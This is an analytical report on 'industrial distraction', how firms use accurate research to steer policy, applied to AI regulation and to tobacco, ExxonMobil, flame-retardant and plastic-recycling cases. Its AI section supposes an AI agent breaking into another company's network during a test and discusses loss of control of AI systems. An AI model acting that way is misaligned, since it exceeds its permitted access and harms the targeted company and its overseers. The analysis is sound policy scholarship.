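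The third form draws attention to the side effects of a policy. Politicians with oil and gas backing have publicised scientists' genuine concerns about what wind turbines do to birds and whales. O'Connor and Freeborn give a value of +1 to reducing global warming and −1 to harming birds. If wind power has a 0.8 chance of reducing warming and a 0.5 chance of harming birds, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If new research raises the estimated chance of harming birds to 0.9, the expected value falls to −0.1. This form doesn't involve explaining away, since turbines can slow warming and kill birds at the same time.

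But wind power can have a negative expected value and still be the better choice. An earlier draft of the paper, Freeborn and O'Connor's *Industrial Distraction* (2024), also gives figures for not expanding wind power: a 0.2 chance of reducing warming and the same 0.5 chance of harm to birds. The expected value of doing nothing is therefore −0.3, so wind power is still the better option after the bird research, though its advantage has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2. The research would change the decision only of someone who didn't compare wind power with doing nothing.

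### How far the model carries over to AI

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to technology companies. It argues that these companies steer research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. It cites a Facebook study that held users more responsible for political polarisation than the company's algorithm. This example fits the first form well, because people have observed polarisation and the two explanations compete. The following paragraphs apply the model to catastrophic AI risk, which is this report's own extension.

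Explaining away requires two possible causes of one observed outcome. The accusation against AI firms instead involves two outcomes: present harms, such as discrimination, and catastrophic risks, such as loss of control. Biased hiring software does not explain why engineers might be unable to switch off a future system, so learning about the bias gives no reason to doubt the risk of losing control.

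The catastrophe also hasn't happened. In the obesity example, if the learner doesn't yet know whether obesity is rising, certainty about sedentary life leaves belief in sugary drinks at 0.6. Treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as an observation wouldn't make the argument work. Cruz and colleagues point out that learning about one cause shouldn't change belief in another when the effect is definitely absent and its causes act independently.

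Evidence of present harms might even make catastrophe seem more likely. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* describes networks in which one cause has two effects, as when chickenpox causes fever and spots. If nobody knows whether the cause is present, seeing one effect makes the other more probable. Discrimination and loss of control could be two such effects if both can result from developers' inability to control what their models learn.

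Invented numbers can illustrate how large such an effect might be. Suppose there is an even chance that developers lack this control. If they lack it, the probability of discrimination is 0.8 and that of losing control of a system is 0.2. If they have it, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.02. A rational legislator would then put the probability of losing control at 0.11 before seeing discrimination and at 0.14 afterwards. A firm that publicised discrimination to distract this legislator would make them slightly more worried about catastrophe.

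The first form could still affect how investigators explain warning signs. If an AI agent broke into another company's network during a test, they might blame the model's own tendencies or a mistake by the staff who set up the test. Accurate research on staff mistakes would make the model's tendencies a less likely explanation, just as research on exercise did for soda. The developer would have an interest in funding that research, although staff mistakes might be the actual cause.

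The form of distraction that concerns mitigations applies to AI more easily because it can involve events that haven't happened yet. AI developers can make voluntary commitments, for example to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A legislator who believes these commitments work should expect less danger and see less need for a law, just as people who believed in a vaccine expected less tooth decay. People would notice fairly soon if a tooth decay vaccine didn't work, but a commitment meant to prevent a rare catastrophe could be useless for years without anyone finding out. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that an effective commitment works.

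Lost competitiveness is an example of the side-effects form, and a firm that warns of falling behind China may have accurate evidence. As with wind power, a legislator would need to compare the effects of the rules with what would happen without them, including the risk from unregulated systems and any competitive harm that would occur anyway.

Voluntary commitments are a substitute remedy and the argument about competitiveness is open opposition, so neither is a substitute issue. The form closest to issue substitution fits catastrophic AI risk worst. The model therefore gives little support to the claim that talk of present harms would lead a rational legislator to doubt catastrophic risk. Anyone who makes the accusation has to argue instead that legislators have limited attention or reason badly.

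### Remedies and their difficulties

Rules against scientific fraud wouldn't stop industrial distraction, because it doesn't require fraud. O'Connor and Freeborn's main proposal is to stop firms from choosing which research their money funds. Public bodies would collect the money and give it to the scientists who would best serve the public, so that a soda company, for example, couldn't flood one part of a subject with funding.

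They admit that this would be hard to set up because so much research already depends on industry. Central funders also tend to reward scientists who have won grants before, and some of those scientists may owe their early success to industry. Allocating grants partly by lottery might help. The public body would also have to resist industry's influence, and the history of tooth decay research is discouraging. Kearns and colleagues compared the US National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 request for research proposals line by line with a report that the sugar industry had submitted, and found that the request incorporated 78 per cent of the report. The programme's priorities omitted research that might have hurt sugar sales.

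It is less certain how much the industry changed the institute's views. Eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee had also sat on the sugar industry's expert panel, so the industry's report may already have contained some of the government's ideas. Kearns and colleagues also had only one archive of industry papers and couldn't interview the main participants.

O'Connor and Freeborn's other proposal is to regulate what firms say in public. A law could let Coca-Cola publicise research on inactivity only if the company also mentioned the link between soda and diabetes. In the model, this would fill the gap in the learner's knowledge that makes distraction possible. Free speech protections make such a law difficult to write, especially when every statement it restricts is true.

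The funding proposal would work even less well for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that the companies facing regulation often conduct AI research as well as fund it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that technology companies control much of the data outsiders would need, and that the companies' own scientists usually need permission to publish. A public body could redirect a company's grants to universities, but this wouldn't affect studies the company conducts and keeps to itself.

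## Tobacco: what the internal documents show

American cigarette companies also kept much of their research and planning secret until a leak and a series of lawsuits exposed it. In 1994, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a box of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company released about 4,000 more pages to counter the leak, but Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that those pages filled gaps in the box and made the story more damning. Brown & Williamson also sued to get the papers out of the university's library. The courts sided with the library, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

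Far more documents came out through Minnesota's 1994 lawsuit against the industry. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal papers, a process called discovery. Minnesota's attorney general, Skip Humphrey, broke with precedent by insisting that the state's 1998 settlement make millions of those pages public. The Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies reached with 46 other states that year, also required disclosure. According to *Open doorway to truth*, the resulting archive holds about 70 million pages and has no known equivalent.

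These documents are unusually strong evidence because they record the purpose of what cigarette companies did. The public could see that the companies paid for research and put stickers in shop windows, but the documents also show what staff told each other the research and stickers were for. The archive includes budgets, lobbyists' reports and programme evaluations as well, so researchers can compare a stated aim with what the company chose to measure.

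### Who chose the quotations

No one has read all 70 million pages in the archive. Minnesota's lawyers asked for papers that would help them win, and many of the researchers who have used the archive work in tobacco control. The UCSF Industry Documents Library started its tobacco collection with money from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking body that the Master Settlement Agreement created.

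The published quotations are a tiny selection of the internal documents. For *The “We Card” Program*, a study of one industry programme, Apollonio and Malone (2010) screened more than 30,000 documents and drew on about 200. They had good reason to discard duplicates and irrelevant papers, but readers still see only what they found revealing.

A dispute about sugar shows how inferring influence from industry funding can go wrong. In 2016 UCSF researchers reported that the sugar industry had paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and emphasised fat. Two historians replied that the doctors had already blamed fat before the industry paid them, and that the leading scientist on the other side had taken money from the dairy and egg industries. They called the UCSF interpretation "highly selective", according to Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful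 Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*. The sugar industry did pay for the review, but the doctors might have written much the same thing without the money.

Critics' interpretation of the tobacco documents has held up in court, where the companies could contest it. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major companies liable for civil racketeering in a 1,682-page opinion, summarised in the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. An appeals court upheld part of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation.

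Another weakness, which a trial can't remove, is that many of the people who wrote these memos were asking for money. A consultant who wants a contract, or a lobbyist who wants to keep a budget, has good reason to exaggerate how much a programme will help the industry politically. An admission of failure in the files is therefore more believable than a promise of success.

### Other causes of lung disease

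When research in the 1950s began to link smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies set up their own research body on the advice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the industry disclosed spending more than $300 million through this body over about 40 years. It was willing to disclose this because the spending suggested that the industry was trying to make cigarettes safe.

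Much of the research the industry funded was sound, and some of it led to Nobel prizes. But a lot of it studied basic biology, or viruses and genes as causes of disease, so people learned little about cigarettes from it. The industry also promoted research on asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as causes of lung disease.

The committee also openly disputed that smoking causes cancer. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that in the 1950s it sent pamphlets every two months to hundreds of thousands of journalists, doctors and policymakers, reporting only studies that had found no link between tobacco and cancer. Zocalo Public Square points out that many of these studies were honest work by scientists with no ties to the industry. The pamphlets weren't a distraction, because their readers were still thinking about whether smoking causes cancer. Asbestos,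 by contrast, is a distracting cause, meaning another explanation of the same illness, and research on it fits the explaining-away model about as well as Coca-Cola's research on exercise does.

By the 1980s the argument over smoking had moved on to secondhand smoke. In 1988 Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Lorillard created the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its stated mission was to fund high-quality, objective research on indoor air, according to *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996). Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes a less neutral purpose, to "expand interest beyond the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke" (secondhand smoke).

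In 1986 the tobacco industry's lobbying organisation, the Tobacco Institute, hired a small ventilation company. Its chief executive, Gray Robertson, toured the country telling reporters and legislators that the problem was "sick" buildings, the airtight offices of the period. Robertson wrote to a Philip Morris vice president that despite massive media attention, nobody had noticed who was paying. When a former employee sued in 1992, Robertson admitted that his company took hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from the industry.

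Bad ventilation is a distracting cause because it competes with smoke as an explanation for an office worker's cough. But formaldehyde, pesticides and radon, which the industry publicised, are also problems in their own right. A legislature would need separate hearings and experts to address them, and could deal with all of them without restricting smoking at work. Indoor air quality could therefore also work as a substitute issue if a legislator saw it as a new item of business rather than as an explanation for workers' symptoms.

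The origins of one study are especially well documented. In April 1991 the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved a plan to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from releasing an assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke, and to hold off legislation at every level of government. That August the committee heard proposals for research aimed at the federal workplace safety regulator. The stated objective, quoted in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, was to encourage a ventilation standard and "discourage adoption of a smoking ban". In 1993 and 1994 the Center for Indoor Air Research paid a chemist at a government laboratory to measure people's exposure to smoke in 16 cities. He concluded that people were exposed to more smoke at home than at work and that the regulator's estimates were much too high. Critics found serious biases in the selection of volunteers,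 which lowered the measurements.

Here the industry wrote down the policy it wanted about two years before anyone collected the data. That is close to the best possible evidence of what the industry wanted from the study, but it doesn't show that the chemist shared that aim.

There is much weaker evidence that any of this delayed regulation. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, a decade after the industry set up its research committee, and the EPA published its assessment at the start of 1993 despite the plan. Restrictions on smoking did come slowly, but the companies were also denying the evidence outright, lobbying and going to court, so nobody can say how much of the delay, if any, was due to the research on asbestos or sick buildings.

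### Ventilation in place of smoking bans

Philip Morris estimated in 1992 that smoke-free workplaces would lead more people to quit and would reduce cigarette consumption by 11 to 15 per cent. By then the industry had realised that it would have no credibility if it opposed every restriction, so it needed one it could support.

Philip Morris settled on a strategy it called accommodation, in which smokers and nonsmokers would share offices, bars and restaurants, with separate sections and better ventilation to reduce conflict. In 1990 Matt Winokur, who directed the company's regulatory affairs, wrote in a memo that Robertson had concentrated on identifying the "problem" of sick buildings and that the company now needed experts to supply a solution. He suggested creating an "industry" of consultants who would promote ventilation as the answer to all sorts of indoor air problems. Philip Morris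 later stated its objective as "reasonable accommodation of smokers to protect long-term viability of PM".

Ventilation was a substitute remedy because it addressed the target issue, the harm from secondhand smoke, but less effectively than a ban. The Surgeon General had concluded in 1986 that separating smokers from nonsmokers in the same air space reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. Enough ventilation to control the health risks would have cost more than any bar could afford.

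In 1990 Philip Morris gave $1 million to a professor in Virginia to test a ventilation system that released air slowly at floor level and filtered it. An internal assessment concluded that nicotine levels would be so high that smoking indoors "may not be possible". The following year the company and its public relations firm announced that the system cut airborne material from tobacco smoke to a tenth of the level in an ordinary room. One announcement said the system could help prevent sick building syndrome, but neither mentioned nicotine or claimed that the system made secondhand smoke harmless. Philip Morris remained cautious about such claims for years. The notes for a 1999 seminar on accommodation stated that the content did not "purport to address health effects attributed to smoking", which suggests that the company did not believe ventilation made smoke safe.

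The chemist who ran the 16-city study also measured the air in the Black Dog Pub in Toronto, which had installed one of these systems. He reported that the air in the nonsmoking section was not significantly different from the air in places that banned smoking. He had also measured particles in the smoking section but left out those figures, along with any estimate of what the staff breathed. Another scientist measured fine particles in the smoking section at nine times the outdoor level. Canadian restaurant and hotel associations used the published study to argue that bans were unnecessary.

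*The so-called "Spanish model"* describes how Philip Morris took its accommodation programmes abroad. An international hotel and restaurant association publicly ran the programmes, while the company's regulatory affairs department planned and paid for them. One version gave smokers separate rooms, another let smokers and non-smokers sit together in small bars, and a third put smoking lounges in places such as Spanish airports.

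*“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* quotes a British American Tobacco plan for 2000 to 2002 that explicitly called for using accommodation "to lobby for the delay of further restrictions on public smoking". The company also tried to shift public attention in China from secondhand smoke to the prevention of liver disease. Liver disease is a substitute issue because preventing it does nothing to reduce secondhand smoke. Chinese restrictions on smoking stayed weak, but the Chinese state owns the country's dominant cigarette maker, which could explain that on its own.

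The industry's ventilation strategy mostly failed in the United States. In a 1999 plan, Philip Morris staff admitted that ventilation companies still did not see accommodation as a business opportunity, eleven years after the company had first hoped they would take over promoting it. The industry had also lobbied the American society of heating and ventilation engineers for a standard that allowed for smoking, but the standard the society published in 1999 assumed there would be no smoking. Landlords and local governments also adopted smoke-free rules for apartment buildings. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* found that these rules succeeded despite the industry's efforts and may have added momentum to the federal smoke-free rule for public housing.

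Britain provides the best evidence of delay. In 1999 its government adopted a charter drawn up with the industry's allies in the hospitality trade. A pub could comply by writing a smoking policy and putting up a sign, and the sign could say that smoking was unrestricted. This weaker remedy was still official policy in late 2003, although few businesses complied, and England did not ban smoking in pubs until 2007. The charter delayed a ban only if ministers would otherwise have legislated sooner, which is plausible but could not be shown from the companies' files. Ministers may have liked the charter because they wanted to avoid a fight with publicans.

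### Programmes to stop children smoking

*The Development of Tobacco Industry Strategy* (1982), an industry-wide plan, listed good causes for the industry to support. Some were related to tobacco, including youth smoking and fire safety, since cigarettes start house fires. The list also included teenage pregnancy and handicapped children, which had nothing to do with tobacco. The plan recommended all of these causes as ways to improve the industry's image, so it is weak evidence of an intent to fill legislators' time.

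In a proposal from the same year, the Tobacco Institute hoped that a youth programme would "reverse political trends" as well as help the industry's image, according to SourceWatch's *Proposal for an industry youth program*. The institute launched its Responsible Living programme in September 1984 with *Helping Youth Decide*, a booklet for parents and teenagers. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns I* reports that it produced the booklet with a national association of state education boards, which gave the industry a respectable partner.

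The most explicit statement of purpose is a three-page discussion paper that the Tobacco Institute wrote in January 1991. The institute said its youth programmes supported its objective of discouraging restrictions on cigarette advertising, and reinforced the belief that children smoke because of peer pressure, not advertising. The programmes also helped in "seizing the political center and forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme". The institute planned to bait campaigners into criticising a programme for children and then present them to reporters as unreasonable. SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Youth Smoking Prevention Program Discussion Paper* quotes these passages and notes that the institute nowhere gave reducing youth smoking as a purpose. The American Legacy Foundation funded SourceWatch's tobacco pages, but anyone can check the original in the public archive.

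The companies' measures of success support the same conclusion. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz's analysis of nearly 500 documents. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the industry's youth programmes as a legislative tool. In 1991 Philip Morris wrote that it would judge its youth initiatives by whether they led to fewer bills restricting its sales and marketing, and to the passage of bills it liked. Landman and colleagues found no industry study of whether the programmes stopped anyone from smoking. The absence of such a study proves little in an archive this size, but it is telling given the detailed records of press coverage and legislation.

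An executive could sincerely want both fewer children to smoke and fewer laws. Judge Kessler considered the companies' side but found that they had not designed their youth programmes to prevent youth smoking effectively, as the American Lung Association reports.

The largest American programme was We Card, which the Tobacco Institute created in 1995 to train shop staff to check young customers' ages. The industry spent more than $20 million on it between 1995 and 1997. By 1998 nine governors and five state attorneys general had endorsed it, and police officers were handing out its stickers. The coalition that ran We Card concluded that its training was "evidence that further restrictions and taxes aren't necessary", and later sent We Card materials to congressional hearings to help stop new restrictions.

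Apollonio and Malone found little sign that the programme reduced sales to minors. In 1996 a North Carolina newspaper reported that more than a quarter of shop workers failed to ask minors for identification even after receiving the materials. Others asked, saw that the customer was too young, and sold the cigarettes anyway. In 2003 Philip Morris cited research that young people got only 19 per cent of their cigarettes from shops, so even perfect checks would have left more than four-fifths of their supply in place.

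Apollonio and Malone sometimes infer more from the figures than is justified. The coalition distributed nearly 20,000 kits in Florida and 640 in Alaska, and they suggest that Florida's number might have been a response to the state's new anti-smoking campaign. But Florida had about 24 times as many people as Alaska, which accounts for most of the difference.

Of the industry's well-documented American campaigns, its youth programmes came closest to offering a substitute issue. The cause was real and popular, governors wanted to be associated with it, and it cost the companies little. Landman and colleagues found no evidence that the programmes ever discussed nicotine addiction or the other dangers of smoking. The programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults, so a legislator could work hard on youth smoking without addressing the harm cigarettes did to adults, who bought most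 of them. Youth smoking is therefore a substitute issue if the target issue is disease among adult smokers or smoke in restaurants. It is an imperfect substitute, because a programme that kept children from starting would eventually mean fewer adult smokers. If the target is children's smoking itself, We Card was a substitute remedy that the industry offered in place of limits on advertising.

The programmes seem to have failed as prevention. The Surgeon General's 2012 report, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes, concluded that they had shown no effect on how many young people smoked.

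It is harder to tell whether the programmes worked politically. The endorsements show that the industry won allies, and We Card's materials reached the hearings they were meant to influence. But the industry still settled in 1998, at the height of We Card's popularity, and the settlements dissolved the Tobacco Institute. The companies then cut We Card's budget from $9.5 million in 1996 to $3.4 million, partly to help pay for the settlements.

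Comparing states with and without the industry's programmes is not a reliable way to tell whether they prevented regulation, because the industry chose where to run them. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign that supposedly encouraged parents to keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people, and used it to reassure politicians that they had no need to regulate. This timing is good evidence that the campaign was meant to prevent regulation. It also means that states with the campaign were already more likely than others to pass restrictions, so they might have passed more of them even if the campaign had persuaded several legislatures not to act. A fair test would compare states that were equally close to acting, some with the campaign and some without.

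## Fossil fuel and chemical firms: advertisements, recordings and investigations

Oil, chemical and plastics companies have never had to open their files on the scale that cigarette companies did. People who suspect them of substitution have had to rely on other evidence, including newspaper advertisements, a secretly recorded conversation, tax records, and old industry papers that campaigners collected with lawsuits in mind.

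### ExxonMobil's choice of words

For decades Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space in The New York Times for "advertorials", advertisements written like editorials. In 2021 Geoffrey Supran, a researcher at Harvard, and Naomi Oreskes, the historian who had studied the tobacco industry's pamphlets, compared the advertorials on climate change with what the company wrote elsewhere. Their sample of 180 documents from 1972 to 2014 included 32 internal papers, 76 advertorials and peer-reviewed research that the company had funded, according to DeSmog's *New Study Decodes ExxonMobil's 'Modern' Climate Misinformation* (2021).

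Supran and Oreskes used software to find words and phrases that were much more common in one group of documents than in another. Suppose "consumers" appeared 10 times per 10,000 words in a company's advertising and once per 10,000 words in its internal papers. The word would then count as typical of what the company told the public.

In public, ExxonMobil wrote about "consumers", "energy demand" and people's "needs" as both the cause of climate change and the way to deal with it. Worland (2021) reported in *ExxonMobil Wants You to Take Responsibility for Climate Change, Study Says* that in private the company wrote about "fossil fuel use" and "fossil fuel combustion". The word most typical of its public statements was "risk". In a 2005 corporate report, it printed a question from a member of the public asking why it wouldn't recognise that climate change was real. The company answered that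 it recognised "the risk of climate change".

Researchers who quote company documents are often accused of cherry-picking the worst lines. Supran said that he and Oreskes had avoided this by looking at "the whole cherry tree", and software does treat every word alike. But most of the internal documents had already been published by journalists and others, who tend to publish the striking ones, so that part of the sample had been selected before the analysis began.

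Some of the gap in wording between the internal documents and the advertisements would appear at any company, even an honest one, because scientists writing to each other are likely to mention combustion and advertisements in a national newspaper are likely to mention consumers. A better comparison would be between the advertorials and what the company's publicists wrote while planning them. The nearest thing to this is "semantic infiltration", a phrase from a former Mobil public affairs officer that Supran used for the way companies shape public debate through their choice of words.

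Comparing advertisements over time avoids part of this problem, because an advertisement from 1995 and one from 2009 are the same kind of document. Supran and Oreskes found that the company's public statements moved in the mid-2000s from open doubt about climate science to vaguer talk of risk. We would expect this shift if the firm turned to subtler tactics after open opposition stopped working. But the scientific evidence was also getting stronger, so an honest company would have dropped its doubts too.

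ExxonMobil's spokesman, Casey Norton, called the research "clearly part of a litigation strategy", according to Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*. He accused Oreskes of a financial connection to Sher Edling, a firm that represents cities and states suing oil companies. He added that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported the research, was also helping finance such lawsuits. Oreskes and Supran replied that in 2017 she had billed the firm for 3.5 hours of checking a brief's historical accuracy, and that their other legal work was unpaid.

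Norton had a point, since Supran said he hoped the research would serve as evidence in court. But anyone with the same documents can repeat the counts. The authors' sympathies matter more for their inferences, such as Supran's description of the company's language as "propaganda".

In an earlier study, published in 2017, Supran and Oreskes read the documents one at a time and concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public about climate change. They later extended the study to 1,448 advertisements. ExxonMobil disputed that work in the journal that had published it. Only the 2021 study bears on substitution, because the 2017 study is about denial, which is open opposition.

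By the rough test from earlier, the advertorials offered a substitute remedy. Using less energy reduces emissions, so asking consumers to be efficient addresses climate change, but it leaves the producers alone. BP similarly promoted the "carbon footprint", the amount of greenhouse gas that a person's activities cause. Supran credits BP with popularising the term in the mid-2000s. An oil company that encourages people to consider their own footprints presents emissions as something that drivers and householders cause. But someone who works out their footprint may notice how little they can change alone and start supporting a fuel tax. Researchers have not obtained BP's internal papers to compare with its public statements, so the claim about its purpose rests on who stood to benefit.

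The sources don't measure either campaign's effect on policy. Worland wrote that many Americans have come to believe that individuals should bear the burden of tackling climate change, but people had reasons to believe this before BP promoted the idea. Polls cited by DeSmog show that the share of Americans who thought human activity causes climate change rose from under half in 2014 to 57 per cent in 2020. This suggests that the softer language didn't stop people from accepting the science, but the polls don't show whether it made them want less regulation.

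### A carbon tax as a talking point

Intent is easier to establish when a lobbyist describes it. In May 2021 Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior director in ExxonMobil's Washington office, who thought he was talking to recruiters. Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast parts of the call on 30 June.

ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax, which charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases. *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* (Volcovici, 2021) reports that McCoy, the lobbyist, called the tax a "nonstarter". He said that "nobody is going to propose a tax on all Americans" and that the cynical side of him knew it, but that supporting the tax gave the company an answer when people asked what it supported.

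McCoy also described lobbying influential senators to weaken the climate measures in President Biden's infrastructure plan. He said of the company's past, "Did we aggressively fight against some of the science? Yes." In a July 2021 letter to McCoy, the House Oversight Committee (2021) quoted this statement and invited him to an interview.

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, publicly apologised and said the remarks didn't reflect the company's positions, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). The videos appeared "substantially edited" and left an incomplete record of the conversation, according to an August letter to Unearthed on the House Oversight Committee's website (2021).

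A covert recording has an advantage over an advertisement, because McCoy didn't expect the public to hear it. But a lobbyist talking to a recruiter has reason to exaggerate how shrewd he is, as did the consultants who pitched programmes to the tobacco industry. Dan Easley, a former colleague, laughed when the same investigators asked whether ExxonMobil had won much under President Trump, and said there were too many wins to categorise. Other evidence that the company had disputed climate science makes McCoy's account of the past easier to trust, but no similar evidence confirms his account of the tax.

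News reports also went somewhat further than his words. The Guardian described the tax as a ploy "intended to stall more serious measures". In the quotations, McCoy says that the tax won't pass and that supporting it is useful for publicity. A company might support such a tax to improve its image without planning to divert legislators from other measures. The recording is therefore good evidence that at least one senior lobbyist considered the support insincere, and weaker evidence of an intent to displace other measures.

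His remarks could even be consistent with a sincere preference for a carbon tax. Someone at ExxonMobil might have thought a tax better than a collection of separate regulations while knowing that Congress would never pass one, just as many people support policies that have no chance. The company's sincerity would show in how it behaved when a carbon tax did have a chance, for instance in whether it spent money lobbying for a particular bill.

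If the company was using the carbon tax as a substitute, it was an unusual one, because a carbon tax could greatly reduce emissions and be very expensive for an oil company. The tobacco industry's substitutes were cheap even if governments adopted them, whereas supporting a carbon tax was cheap only because the tax was unlikely to pass.

Suppose a carbon tax would cost a firm $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of passing, while a clean electricity rule would cost it $2 billion and has a 40 per cent chance. The expected cost (cost times probability) is $100 million for the tax and $800 million for the rule. If the firm's support for the tax draws enough attention away from the rule to cut its chance to 30 per cent, the firm's expected cost falls by $200 million. But if the same support raises the tax's chance from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected cost rises by $200 million, which cancels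 the saving. These invented figures show why a firm would try this only with a policy that it was very sure would fail even with the firm's support.

Biden's infrastructure plan lost most of its ambitious climate measures, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2021). This is poor evidence that the carbon tax worked as a substitute, because the company's professed support for a tax hadn't kept those measures out of the original plan, and McCoy described lobbying senators directly to remove them.

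The recording put the company on a congressional agenda. In a report carried on Michigan Public (2021), NPR expected McCoy's comments to feature in hearings on the oil industry's role in the fight against climate change.

### From cigarettes to sofas

A cigarette that falls onto a sofa can smoulder until the sofa catches fire. Cigarette makers could have reduced the danger by selling cigarettes that go out when nobody is puffing on them, and by the late 1970s some campaigners wanted a law requiring this. The companies openly opposed the idea, arguing that smokers wouldn't accept such cigarettes, that no test could reliably identify a safe one, and that the changes might make the smoke more toxic.

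The companies also courted the people legislators would consult about fires. The encyclopedia article *Fire Safety*, which draws on the tobacco industry's internal documents, describes generous grants to fire departments and fire service organisations, support for fire safety programmes, and an effort to shift public discussion to broader fire safety issues. In a 1984 training session, a Philip Morris executive said that friendships with these groups would give the industry credibility and access it ordinarily lacked.

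The tobacco industry's most useful ally was the National Association of State Fire Marshals, made up of each state's senior fire officials. The Chicago Tribune's 2012 series *Playing with Fire* reported that Peter Sparber, a former Tobacco Institute executive, helped to organise the association and then to set its national agenda. The tobacco industry was paying him for work that the marshals thought was voluntary. Sparber gave them arguments that changing furniture would prevent more fires than changing cigarettes, and he shaped their requests for federal rules on flame-retardant furniture.

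This served both cigarette makers, who wanted the furniture to be seen as the problem, and chemical companies, which wanted to sell flame retardants to furniture makers. Furniture makers across the United States put the chemicals into foam cushions, partly because California required furniture to pass a test with a small flame like a candle's. The Tribune's reporters concluded that the chemicals don't slow fires, and that they migrate into people's bodies and are linked to cancer, developmental problems and impaired fertility, according to a summary by IRE (2012), an association of investigative reporters.

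By 2011 the chemical companies were defending the market for flame retardants with little help from tobacco companies. When a California bill threatened to reduce the chemicals' use, Citizens for Fire Safety, a self-described coalition of ordinary people, sent the burn expert David Heimbach to testify against it. Heimbach told legislators that babies had died at his Seattle hospital of burns from candle fires.

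The Association of Health Care Journalists describes how the Tribune's reporters checked both stories. Patricia Callahan used tax records and lobbying disclosures to show that the three largest makers of flame retardants had founded and funded the group. Sam Roe searched 16 years of the county medical examiner's records and found nobody who had died the way Heimbach described. The group paid Heimbach $240,000 in 2010 and 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, denied any involvement in the campaign until a leading industry consultant contradicted it.

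Records like these are hard to dispute because nobody compiled them to make a case against the companies. They can show who paid for a campaign and whether a witness's story was true, but not what a company hoped to achieve. In the flame retardant case, the tobacco documents reveal some of the cigarette makers' aims, but nothing comparable has come out for the chemical companies. Those companies sold flame retardants, so they had no need of a substitute issue and may only have been protecting their product.

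The cigarette makers, however, did offer a substitute. If the target issue is deaths from fires, flame-retardant furniture is a substitute remedy, and a bad one if the Tribune was right that the chemicals don't work. "Broader fire safety" is closer to a substitute issue, because a fire department could spend a grant on preventing kitchen fires and do nothing about fires started by cigarettes.

New York eventually required every cigarette sold there to pass a fire safety test, starting in June 2004. By the end of August 2009, another 29 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws, according to a position paper by the U.S. Fire Administration (USFA, 2009). New York estimated that deaths in fires from smoking materials had fallen by a third. *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities* later allowed for differences in states' populations, economies and housing,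 and found that the laws had reduced both fires and deaths.

The fire marshals changed sides too. In 2005, Elizabeth Barbeau and colleagues traced this shift through the tobacco industry's documents. FireRescue1 reported that Jim Burns, the president of the marshals' association, called on tobacco companies to end the patchwork of state laws by agreeing to sell only fire-safe cigarettes.

The furniture rules took longer to change. Citizens for Fire Safety closed after the Tribune's series, and its founders moved their lobbying to an alliance within the American Chemistry Council, according to SourceWatch's *Citizens for Fire Safety*. In 2013 California replaced its open-flame test with one that uses a smouldering source, much like a cigarette, and that manufacturers can pass without flame retardants. Congress later made that standard national from 2021. The old rules outlasted the cigarette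 makers' need for them because the rules had created a market for flame retardants that other companies wanted to keep.

It is unclear how much of the decades-long delay in cigarette laws was due to the industry's alliance with the fire service. Internal documents describe the alliance as a success, but the people who wrote them had budgets to defend. The industry was also lobbying openly against the laws throughout, and Congress was reluctant to regulate cigarettes in general. The marshals' change of sides doesn't settle the question either, because the laws may have influenced the association as much as it influenced them. By the time Burns made his appeal, New York, Vermont and California had passed laws, and Burns was New York's fire administrator as well as the association's president.

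### Recycling plastic

Plastics companies' more familiar answer to the harm their products cause is that people should recycle them. In February 2024 the Center for Climate Integrity, a nonprofit that supports lawsuits against oil companies, published *The Fraud of Plastic Recycling*. The report argued that oil and plastics companies had promoted recycling for decades despite knowing that it couldn't deal with the waste.

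An industry document from the 1980s stated that recycling "cannot be considered a permanent solid waste solution". In 1994, according to the report covered by E&E News, an Eastman Chemical employee told an industry conference that people would probably one day realise that recycling would not solve the problem. The same year, an Exxon Chemical executive told staff of the plastics trade association that his company was committed to recycling activities but not to the results.

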